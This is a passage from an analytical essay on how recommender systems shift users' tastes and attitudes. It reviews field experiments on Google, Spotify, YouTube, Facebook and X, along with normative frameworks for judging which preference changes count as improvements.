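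Beyond a single step, no experiment on real users can measure the path-specific effect without further assumptions, because nobody can observe how a person would respond if a video had affected everything about her except her tastes. Designers have to calculate the effect in a simulation, so they need a good model of how users change, as Carroll and colleagues do.

### Limiting the size and speed of change

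Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would allow a system to influence people's preferences up to a limit. They call this "bounded influence". Let Δ(t) be the distance between a person's expected preferences at step t under the new system and under a baseline. A system is acceptable only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

B is a budget for influence over the whole period, and Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change.

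The formulas don't quite work as intended. Suppose a ranker raises a viewer's interest in history to 0.1 above the baseline at the first step, 0.2 at the second and 0.3 at the third, where it stays. With δ_max at 0.35 and B at 2, the running total reaches 2.1 at the eighth step and exceeds the limit, though the shift hasn't grown since the third. A lasting shift adds to the total at every step, so even a small, welcome one will eventually exceed B. A sudden jump to 0.3 at the first step would still satisfy δ_max, because the rule caps the size of the gap from the baseline, not how quickly it grows. To limit speed, the rule would have to cap the change in Δ from one step to the next.

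The distance also compares averages, so a company would need to calculate it for each user separately. If the company calculated it for all users together, a ranker that pushed half of them to the left and half to the right by the same amount would appear to have no influence.

The proposal has the advantage of allowing different baselines for different settings. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, since a good tutor is supposed to change what students care about. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect harms such as addiction or discrimination. They leave the budget, the cap and the measure of distance for others to choose, and report no experiments.

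### Partial tests on real data

Recent work has tested parts of these methods on real data. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) comes closest to Carroll and colleagues' estimation step. It fits a choice model to Netflix viewing data and summarises each member's history as a current preference state. The study uses randomness in the recommendations, some of it deliberately introduced, to help separate what people like from what the service showed them. It then checks the model against how viewers actually switched between titles. This gives much stronger evidence about choice than a simulation can, but the study doesn't test a penalty on preference shifts.

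Any live test would also have to account for the recommender continuing to learn from users' responses. In a field experiment described in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a temporary change to the feed affected what users were shown even after the change ended, because their responses had updated the system's estimate of their tastes. A rise in viewing afterwards would therefore not show that their tastes had changed.

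Surveying people directly would give a more realistic idea of natural preference change than a random feed does. *HorizonBench* (2026) includes a dataset in which 160 people rated the same 52 items in seven surveys and forecast their own later ratings. Data like these can show how much stated preferences change over a few months of ordinary life.

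## What experiments on real users have found

For more than a decade, researchers have run experiments on how recommenders change people. They know most about behaviour, which platforms already log. They know less about political attitudes, which they have to measure with surveys, and least about tastes.

### Learning to ignore advertisements

The best-documented slow change is in people's willingness to click on the advertisements on Google's search page. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, call a decrease in this willingness "ads blindness" and an increase "sightedness". Mladenov and colleagues cite this change in support of their Choc-Kale model.

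Running a test for longer isn't enough to measure slow changes in users' behavior, because the results also include the test's immediate effect. Suppose Google shows one group of users more ads for three months. The group's clicks change on the first day, because there are more ads to click on, and then change again slowly as users learn how useful the ads are. The immediate effect is often much larger, and it varies with the season and with other updates to the search page. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for this variation with a statistical model. The immediate effect can also be the opposite of the long-term effect. In an example from *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, a search engine that returns worse results gets more searches at first but later loses users.

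Google's solution was to end the treatment and keep measuring. Both groups go back to seeing the same ads, so any remaining difference should come from what users learned earlier. In a hypothetical example, one group sees extra ads for three months. After the extra ads stop, that group clicks on 2.7% of ads, while the control group clicks on 3.0%. The extra ads have then reduced people's willingness to click by a tenth.

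This design gives no results until the treatment ends. To follow the learning as it happened, the researchers also showed the extra ads to a different random set of users each day. These users had spent nearly all their time with the normal number of ads. On a given day, both they and the long-term group saw the extra ads, so a difference in their clicks reflected their different histories.

Hohnhold and colleagues plotted the results of ten changes to how many ads Google showed or how it ranked them. In each case, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, and a single learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) attribute these shifts to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on, measured by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it led to.

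Google acted on these findings in 2011 by changing its ad-ranking formula to account for the long-term effect of showing an ad, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business.

This is strong evidence that people respond to the quality of what a system shows them, and that the response takes months to develop. But the change is probably closer to a belief than a taste, since users learned whether ads were worth their attention. The study also measured whole groups and identified users by browser cookies, so people who deleted their cookies dropped out. Hohnhold and colleagues thought this was unlikely to have produced the results, because there is no obvious reason why ad quality would predict such a bias.

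### More varied pages and narrower listening

Wilhelm, Ramanathan and Gillenwater (2018), in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, tested a way to make YouTube's recommendations more varied. A determinantal point process is a statistical model that gives a set of items a higher score if they are individually good and a lower one if they resemble each other. In the standard form of the model, two videos with qualities q₁ and q₂ and a similarity of s score

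q₁² · q₂² · (1 − s²)

Two clips of quality 1 with a similarity of 0.9 together score 0.19. If a clip of quality 0.6 replaces one of them and has a similarity of 0.1 to the other, the score rises to 0.36, so the model ranks the more varied pair higher.

Wilhelm and colleagues report substantial increases in short- and long-term engagement. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) reports that a later YouTube method, which tries to cover the different purposes a viewer may have in opening the page, raised the number of daily active users. Both results could have occurred without any change in taste, because a viewer who has always liked both cooking and football will get more from a page that offers both.

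A Spotify experiment tested what happens after personalised recommendations stop. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues studied 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in April and May 2019, everyone had a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. For one group, a model picked the podcasts from each person's music history. The other group saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country.

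Personalised recommendations increased the number of podcasts played per user by 29%, but they also narrowed the range each person listened to and made listeners less like each other. The researchers measured the variety in each person's listening by entropy, which is zero when it all falls in one category and rises as it spreads across more. A listener who divides her time equally between comedy and news has an entropy of 0.69, and one who spends 90% of it on comedy and 10% on news has 0.33. Among people who played any podcasts, average entropy was about 11.5% lower with personalised recommendations.

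People with personalised recommendations on the home screen also played 10% more podcasts from other parts of the app, such as search, and their listening there was about 3% less varied. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may therefore affect people's preferences. But Spotify removed the recommendation shelf as soon as a user had played or followed any podcast. Someone who liked the first episode had to find the second elsewhere, which would produce some of this effect even if their tastes hadn't changed.

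After the two weeks, the differences between the groups shrank quickly, and some disappeared. This suggests that most of the change was in behaviour rather than tastes. The result also differs from Dean and Morgenstern's model, in which a user's tastes stay wherever the recommender has moved them. But a single shelf for two weeks is a small intervention, and Spotify changed how often it promoted podcasts in the following months, which makes the later comparison less reliable.

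### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

One of China's largest short-video apps ran a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should get some sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes the campaign, which was also a randomised experiment run from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform assigned 10% of its users to the treatment group and the rest to the control group, and Luo, Yao and Zhang analysed a sample of 100,000 from each.

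When someone in the treatment group used the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranker added a bonus to the scores of the reminder videos until one had appeared in that person's feed. Nobody therefore received more than one reminder because of the bonus. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day, so over the eight days the campaign changed at most about one recommendation in 3,200.

The treatment group spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. Among people who never used the app at night during the experiment, the two groups didn't differ, as expected if the reminders caused the increase. Late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the week after the campaign and 3.6% higher in the eighth week. The effect on total use was a little under 1% for six weeks, but in three of those weeks it wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level.

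Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been underestimating some users' interest in celebrities. It rarely showed these users celebrity videos, so it had little data to correct its estimate. The campaign made it show them one, and they responded well. The recommender then updated its estimate of their tastes, and after the bonus ended it still chose videos they liked better.

Several results support this account. The mix of videos in people's feeds changed and didn't change back. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign grew more than others. People also watched a larger share of what the app recommended in almost every category. Their use of live streams, which the video ranker doesn't control, stayed the same, so they hadn't simply become more attached to the app.

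But the researchers inferred the recommender's learning from its output without observing its internal estimates, and parts of the evidence are weak. Celebrity videos rose from about 2.03% of the feed to 2.06% during the campaign, while games, astrology and anime all gained more in relative terms. If the app recommends different things at night, people who stayed up later would have seen a different mix anyway. The estimated effects were largest among people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos, as the researchers expected, but the differences between groups aren't statistically significant.

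Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the effects look unusually large for such a small change to the feed. Only 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the whole effect came from people who saw a reminder because of the bonus, one clip nearly doubled their late-night use that week.

If their account is right, the app detected a taste that people already had. Viewing would have risen similarly if the clip had created the taste, so the logs can't show which happened. The experiment didn't measure sleep or wellbeing, so it can't show whether users were worse off, but viewing rose between 1 and 5 a.m., the opposite of what the campaign was meant to achieve.

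The result also complicates Google's method of ending a treatment and then comparing the groups. Search ads depend mainly on what someone has just typed, but a personalised feed also depends on past responses, so a lasting difference in viewing could come from what users remember or from the data the recommender has stored about them.

### Ratings that change people's own ratings

Laboratory experiments have measured liking more directly. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) tested whether the rating a system predicts for someone affects the rating that person then gives. Many services have shown customers such predictions, for instance that they would probably give a film four stars.

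An earlier workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, describes the first of the three experiments. The analysis covered 206 people who watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom, which none of them had seen, and rated it from 1 to 5. Most of them also saw a prediction of how much they would like it, while a control group saw none. The researchers made up the predictions and randomly assigned people a low one of 1.5 or a high one of 4.5. Some people saw the prediction before the episode and others afterwards. The researchers told some of them that the system was still in an early stage of development, to make the prediction seem less reliable.

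In the second experiment, a working recommender predicted each person's rating of a television programme, and the researchers raised or lowered the prediction. In the third, they used jokes and shifted the predictions by different amounts for the same person.

People's ratings moved towards the predictions, and larger shifts in the predictions had proportionally larger effects. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they were not just repeating a number they had recently seen, as people sometimes do in experiments on anchoring (the tendency to stay close to the first figure they see).

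When a predicted rating influences the rating a user gives, a recommender that learns from ratings seems more accurate than it is and gets worse data. Suppose a user would have given a film 3 stars, but the service predicts 4 and she gives it 3.4. The service's error appears to be 0.6 stars when it was really 1, and the service records a higher rating than she would otherwise have given.

These experiments show that a recommender can influence how much people say they like something, but they don't show a lasting change in taste. Participants gave their ratings right after the programme, and a higher rating doesn't prove that they enjoyed it more or would choose a similar one a month later. The effect also came from a prediction shown to participants, which a full-screen video feed doesn't have.

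### Turning off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram

The polarisation simulations assume that a ranker can change users' political attitudes, which are part of their latent state but distinct from tastes and behaviour. The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, when Meta worked with academic researchers. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual feed with a chronological one for more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform. A chronological feed shows the newest posts first and doesn't predict what the user will respond to.

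In a study published in 2023, researchers switched a sample of Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithmic feed to a chronological one during the 2020 US election campaign. These users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. After three months, the researchers found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other main attitudes.

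Nyhan, Settle and colleagues ran a companion experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, published as *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). They reduced the content people saw from sources that shared their politics by about a third. Users whose feeds were changed saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of the eight attitude measures changed detectably.

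### Bots and slanted recommendations on YouTube

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) examines whether YouTube's recommender leads people to more partisan videos than they would choose themselves. Bots first watched the videos that real users had watched. Some bots then switched to following YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, while others continued with the real user's choices.

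On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real users had chosen. The difference was largest for users who watched a lot of partisan content. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video stopped reflecting that history after about 30 videos, though the home page took longer to adjust.

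This is good evidence about what YouTube was offering, and it counts against the idea that the site steadily pushed partisan viewers towards more extreme material. But a bot has no tastes for recommendations to change. If years of recommendations had already given the real users their partisan tastes, researchers using this method would attribute those tastes to the users rather than to the recommendations.

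In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether politically slanted video recommendations change people's views about policy. They ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations, which they made either balanced or slanted. Even strong slants had only limited effects. The experiments tested short exposures, so they suggest that one sitting has little effect but leave open what a year of slanted recommendations might do.

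### Moving hostile posts on X

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did find an effect after only ten days. They recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. As participants' feeds loaded, a browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and moved those posts down for some people and up for others.

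Participants then rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised ratings by more than two points, and seeing more lowered them by a similar amount. The researchers detected no difference between supporters of the two parties.

The experiment didn't need X's cooperation, and its treatment was much more specific than a switch to a chronological feed. It shows that the order of posts can affect how people feel about their political opponents. Because the researchers chose which posts to move, the experiment doesn't measure how often X's own ranker produces such a change.

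### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the ranking algorithm that X was using. In the summer of 2023, X let people choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers asked 4,965 active US users which feed they already used, randomly assigned each person to one of the two, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

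The researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and the effect of turning it off among the other 3,759, who started on the algorithmic feed.

Turning the algorithm on increased engagement and made people's political views more conservative:

| Among people who started on the chronological feed | Stayed on it | Switched to the algorithm |
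|---|---|---|
| Average share of top policy priorities that were Republican ones | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

The shift was 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary) on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be fairly small or nearly twice the estimate. Party loyalty and feelings towards the two parties didn't change.

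Turning the algorithm off had almost no effect on attitudes. The estimated change in the index was 0.02, and the published figures imply a margin of roughly 0.04 either way. If turning the algorithm off had reversed the effect of turning it on, the index would have moved by about −0.12. This group was three times as large as the group that had the algorithm turned on, so a shortage of participants can't explain the result.

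Gauthier and colleagues think the difference comes from the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many by news organisations. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 14.6% of the chronological one, though liberal posts were still nearly twice as common. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists. Because a chronological feed shows posts from the accounts people follow, they would keep seeing those activists' posts after switching back.

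The researchers also looked at what each person's chronological feed would have contained at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed. This figure is less certain than the main results because only 599 people supplied feeds at this stage.

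Another possible reason for the difference is that people who had actively chosen the chronological feed differ from those who left the default in place, for example in how much control they want over what they see. The difference between turning the algorithm on and off remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out unrecorded ones. The effects seem to have been concentrated among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this properly.

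The change in whom people follow is the finding most relevant to preference shifts, because following someone is a lasting choice about what to see, and the algorithm led people to make it. But people may follow an activist either because their interests have changed or because the algorithm showed them someone they would always have liked.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What changed | Length | Effect on attitudes |
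|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off, on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 3 months | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted or balanced video recommendations | Short exposure | Limited |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved up or down, on X | 10 days | More than 2 points out of 100 in feelings towards the other party |
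| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on, on X | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations on policy and current events |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off, on X | 7 weeks | None detected |

Length of exposure alone can't explain this pattern, since ten days of reordering had an effect and three months of a chronological feed did not. But it may explain why Liu and colleagues found so little, since a few videos probably won't do much to change beliefs people have built up over years.

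What is changed in the feed seems to matter more. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts most likely to affect how people felt about the other party. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil posts but increased political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources.

It also matters whether an experiment turns the algorithm on or off. Guess and colleagues' participants had all been using Facebook's or Instagram's algorithm, so the experiment measured only the effect of turning it off. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect when they turned off X's algorithm. If the algorithm had already influenced whom people followed and what they believed, three months without it might not undo that. The Meta results are therefore good evidence that a chronological feed wouldn't quickly reduce polarisation, but weak evidence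 that the algorithm had never contributed to it.

Yet moving hostile posts down the feed made people feel warmer towards the other party. The browser extension moved these posts down no matter who had written them, whereas a chronological feed keeps showing posts from hostile accounts that a person already follows.

The results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty and dislike of the other side change slowly, while views on current events are easier to shift. This fits their own findings, but Piccardi and colleagues changed feelings about the other party within ten days.

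Differences between platforms may also matter. X is unusually political, and its algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023. A platform can change its ranker during an experiment without telling the researchers, and results may not apply to the same platform two years later.

Small effects are also hard to detect. By a standard calculation, an experiment needs about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.12 standard deviations. For a shift of 0.02, it needs about 39,000, though fewer if the researchers also survey everyone beforehand. A shift that small would hardly matter to one person over seven weeks, but it could matter if it built up over several years or affected a hundred million people.

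### The comparison nobody has made

These experiments on feeds compare an algorithmic feed with a chronological one, personalised recommendations with popular ones, or one order of posts with another. None compares a myopic ranker with a long-horizon one. Two experiments described earlier do, one that Ie and colleagues ran on YouTube for three weeks and one in which Maystre and colleagues followed Spotify users for up to sixty days. Both measured use of the service, not whether people's tastes had changed.

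Google's work on ads comes closest to combining the two. The company added long-term effects to a ranking formula and used studies of user learning to evaluate the change. But people's willingness to click on ads is weak evidence of what they enjoy watching.

No study here has followed the same people's tastes long enough to test the simulations either. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) lists short observation periods as a general limitation of experiments on real platforms. The longest experiments on feeds lasted about three months and measured attitudes. The bedtime study followed people for about nine weeks and measured only what they did on the app.

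The simulations therefore remain largely untested on the points where they disagree. In RecSim, a user who watches more of something she dislikes will probably dislike it more, while in other simulators she comes to like it. No experiment described here randomly assigned people to months of a disliked topic and measured whether they came to like it more or less. The Spotify result casts some doubt on models in which every recommendation has a permanent effect, but that experiment covered two weeks of podcast suggestions.

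The tests outlined earlier would fill this gap by randomly assigning people to a myopic or a long-horizon ranker for months, surveying their tastes, and giving both groups the same recommendations at the end. The bedtime experiment suggests that those final recommendations should come from a system with no record of anyone's past behaviour, so that any difference in what the groups chose would come from the people themselves. Only a platform could easily run such a test, because the test would require control of the ranker and tens of thousands of people willing to answer surveys.

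## Which changes in taste count as improvements

In the SlateQ simulator, the researchers chose a number for each item's quality, so they could check whether users ended up with better videos. On a real platform, somebody has to decide which content is more valuable. Editors could rate videos for accuracy and teaching value, as FEBR's reward requires, but viewers may not want editors to decide what they come to like.

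Suppose two viewers, Nora and Martin, used to spend their evenings watching short comedy clips. Then Nora's feed started showing her long documentaries, and Martin's started showing him videos that made him angry at people he disagrees with. Both came to love what they were shown and are content with their new tastes. Many people would call Nora's change an improvement and hesitate over Martin's, but it is hard to find a rule that separates the two.

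### Old tastes, new tastes and the evenings in between

Suppose both viewers originally rated an evening of comedy at 5 out of 10 and an evening of the new content at 2. After ten evenings of the new content, they rate it at 8. A feed that showed only comedy would not have changed their tastes, so a hundred evenings of it would have been worth 500 points.

A hundred evenings of the new content are worth only 200 when judged by the tastes Nora and Martin held before, so both changes are losses. Dean and Morgenstern use a standard of this kind when they score a recommender by how closely a user's present preferences match her initial ones. A recommender held to this standard would spare Martin the outrage, but it would also keep Nora from coming to love documentaries.

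The same evenings are worth 800, and both changes are gains, when judged by the tastes people held afterwards. By that standard, any other change that leaves people content is also a gain, regardless of how the feed caused it.

A compromise is to score each evening by Martin's tastes that evening. Ten evenings at 2 and ninety at 8 total 740, so both changes count as gains again. Carroll and colleagues, in the 2024 paper that introduced Bob and his conspiracy theories, argue that a recommender trained on accumulated engagement comes closest to this standard, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time. But the standard rewards the ranker for changing people so that they give higher scores. It also assumes that an 8 from the new Martin and a 5 from the old one are on the same scale. If the old Martin knew how the scores were added up, he could rate outrage at −1,000 to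 prevent the change in his tastes, and the new Martin could raise his own ratings in response.

### Same numbers, opposite judgements

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores every action with one reward function. To formalize the problem, Carroll and colleagues instead use a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ (theta) stands for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Actions can change θ, and a person in one state can also score what happens to her in another. Somebody has to choose which reward functions count when a situation is "normatively ambiguous", meaning that no course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

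In one example, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to work out when she is tired and scrolling on the couch. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge gives her energy, and she then scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. She also wants the trainer to nudge her the next times she is tired, though she knows she won't want it then.

These numbers are the same as in Bob's story, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. So a formula that uses only the scores can't imply both that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the recommender should leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues are unsure whether the trainer should nudge Diana, since doing so against her present wishes could be paternalistic. But their argument requires only that the right answers could differ in the two cases.

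The paper compares eight standards, and each has a drawback. The middle column of the table below assumes that Diana starts out tired, that Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories, and that the system runs for at least three steps.

| Whose scores count | Nudge Diana and convert Bob? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Yes | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Yes | Ignores all earlier objections |
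| The person at the start | No | Can lock people into their old tastes |
| The person as she would have developed without the system | No | Gives up on helping her develop further |
| The person at each moment, if her tastes develop exactly as they would have anyway | No | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| The person now, for the next step only | No | Misses later harm, as with clickbait |
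| One chosen version of the person | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose |
| Every version of the person, who must all do at least as well as without the system | No | May rule out all action |

Judging a recommender by its users' original tastes can even favor a system that pushes them away from those tastes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would turn him into a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he was.

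The last standard in the table, which Carroll and colleagues propose, is the most cautious. It would forbid recommending documentaries to Nora, because her old tastes rate them at 2 and comedy at 5. It might still allow funny documentaries, if her old tastes rated them at 5 and her new ones at 7. A feed could gradually move her some way towards documentaries like this, if the catalogue had enough intermediate options. Diana and Bob have no such options, so the system does nothing.

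People manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count, and Carroll and colleagues hope that AI systems can reach similarly acceptable compromises. They also note that their framework has no direct way to express what people want to want in the future.

### What people want to want

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) is about meta-preferences, the preferences people have about their own preferences. Someone may have a guilty pleasure, such as a film she enjoys but wishes she didn't, or she may dislike exercise and be unhappy about disliking it. Ashton and Franklin distinguish these feelings from wanting one's tastes to change in the future. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them because he feels he is missing out, whereas people with a guilty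 pleasure don't necessarily want to lose it.

People also care how their tastes change. A viewer might be happy to develop an interest in history by choosing a course of lectures, but resent acquiring the same interest from a feed designed to keep her online. Ashton and Franklin find the penalty based on random feeds unsatisfactory because it doesn't account for whether a user welcomes the shift.

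This standard can distinguish Nora's case from Martin's. She may have wanted for years to be someone who watches serious films, while he may love the outrage and wish he didn't. But the standard could also favor Martin's change over Nora's, if he thinks decent people ought to be angry and she feels that documentaries are her way of avoiding her own work. Enjoyment doesn't settle the matter, because a person can enjoy something without wanting to be someone who enjoys it.

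Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, connects this idea to authenticity. He draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a person's will is her own when she acts on desires she endorses on reflection. Brown's example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire, and she really wants to paint.

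A recommender has little evidence about such wishes. In one of Brown's examples, a viewer who watches a video for twelve seconds may want more videos like it or may think they are a waste of time, and the log entry is the same either way.

Meta-preferences also change, though Ashton and Franklin think they are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what somebody wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might change both. If a year of outrage has convinced Martin that anger is a virtue, his approval of his new taste may be as much a product of the feed as the taste itself. Designers then have to choose between the old Martin's judgment and the new Martin's, as they did with his ordinary tastes.

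### Two viewers with the same watch time

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows why a platform can't tell from engagement data whether people are watching as they would wish. It compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

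In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. The considered self decides whether to open the app, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. The impulsive self goes straight on to the next item with probability p, whether or not the considered self has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". Each item is worth v on average while the considered self still wants more and nothing afterwards, and every item takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. If the user opens the app, the averages are

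items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wanted to watch and the second covers the extra ones. With v at 6 and W at 1, Nora and Martin might compare like this:

| | Nora | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of still wanting more (q) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Moreishness (p) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Items wanted | 10 | 2 |
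| Extra items | 1 | 9 |
| Total watched | 11 | 11 |
| Net benefit | 49 | 1 |

Nora and Martin both watch 11 items, but Nora gets 49 times as much benefit. Martin can be content with his taste for outrage and still watch far more of it than he wants.

The platform could also misread a change in Martin's behaviour. If it made his feed slightly more moreish, his sessions would grow to 12 items and his net benefit would fall to zero. If the feed became any more moreish, he would stop opening the app. Engineers would see engagement rise steadily and then a loyal user quit without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. This happens even though the platform in their model is trying to make users happy, because it mistakes viewing for happiness.

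Greater moreishness isn't always bad, since content that is hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. To tell the difference, the platform needs evidence from outside the session. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much of their time on the app they regret. Nora would regret one item in 11, and Martin would regret nine in 11. Kleinberg and colleagues also warn against simply minimising regret, because someone who never opens the app has none.

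Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) that suggests many people resemble Martin in this respect. Participants could set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Though they weren't paid to do so, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered self's wishes as the person's real ones. That is reasonable when judging the last nine videos Martin watched that evening, but less reasonable when judging a change in his taste, because his considered self may be the one that thinks he ought to be angry. They also assume that users' tastes stay fixed, so their model can show that a viewer watches too much but not whether he has come to like the wrong thing.

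### What it costs to steer a feed

If the platform can't tell what users want, they may be able to teach it by skipping what they would rather not see. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates what this requires. The user in this model also has two selves, a considered one that decides whether to start on a recommendation and an impulsive one that determines how long she continues.

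In his example, someone at work wants calm music, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. The platform earns more from the singer, because she listens for longer. To get calm music, she has to refuse songs that she would have enjoyed somewhat. Shirali finds that this is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead:

1/(1 − γ) > r_calm / (r_calm − r_singer)

Here γ is the user's discount factor, and each r is her reward from one kind of music. If calm music is worth 5 to her and the singer's songs are worth 4, turning down the singer is worthwhile only if her horizon is longer than 5 recommendations. If it is shorter, she does best to accept the singer every time, and the platform has in effect trained her. The threshold applies when so many other listeners want the singer that the platform recommends those songs by default.

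A button for showing disinterest shortens the required horizon, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Suppose the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music and pressing the button lowers her payoff by 0.2. The required horizon falls from 5 recommendations to 3.2. The platform can learn her wishes from the button, so she no longer has to refuse every song. The nuisance helps to make the signal credible, since people who want the singer have no reason to put up with it.

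Shirali's listener has fixed interests within a session and knows exactly what each kind of music is worth to her. But if she grew fonder of the singer, so that those songs were worth 4.5 to her, the horizon required by his formula would double to 10. Similarly, a feed that strengthens Martin's taste for outrage makes it harder for him to steer away from outrage, even while he would still be better off with something else.

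### The case for shaping tastes well

One view is that designers can't avoid influencing taste, so they should do it well. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) uses the term "preference construction" for the way interacting with a recommender helps form a user's preferences.

Kanwal and Tran make the strongest version of the argument, drawing on decades of research in which people form preferences by acting, using tools and copying others. Even the way people are asked what they want can change their answer. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people liked a medical treatment better when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its death rate, though the odds were identical. If preferences form in this way, users have no untouched tastes for a platform to find and serve, and even a chronological feed influences what they like.

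Society already accepts much deliberate shaping of preferences. Schools try to make children value fairness and tolerance, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Leaving people's existing preferences alone isn't neutral either if those preferences come from addiction. On this view, if a designer refuses to choose a direction, the recommender will still shift preferences toward whatever raises its engagement score. It would be odd to object to a feed that deliberately leads users to documentaries but accept one that leads them to outrage because nobody intended it.

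People can also learn something about themselves from recommendations. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist it called "sapphic". She took the recommendations as a reason to question her sexuality, which a feed limited to her stated tastes might never have prompted her to do.

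### The case against tastes people did not choose

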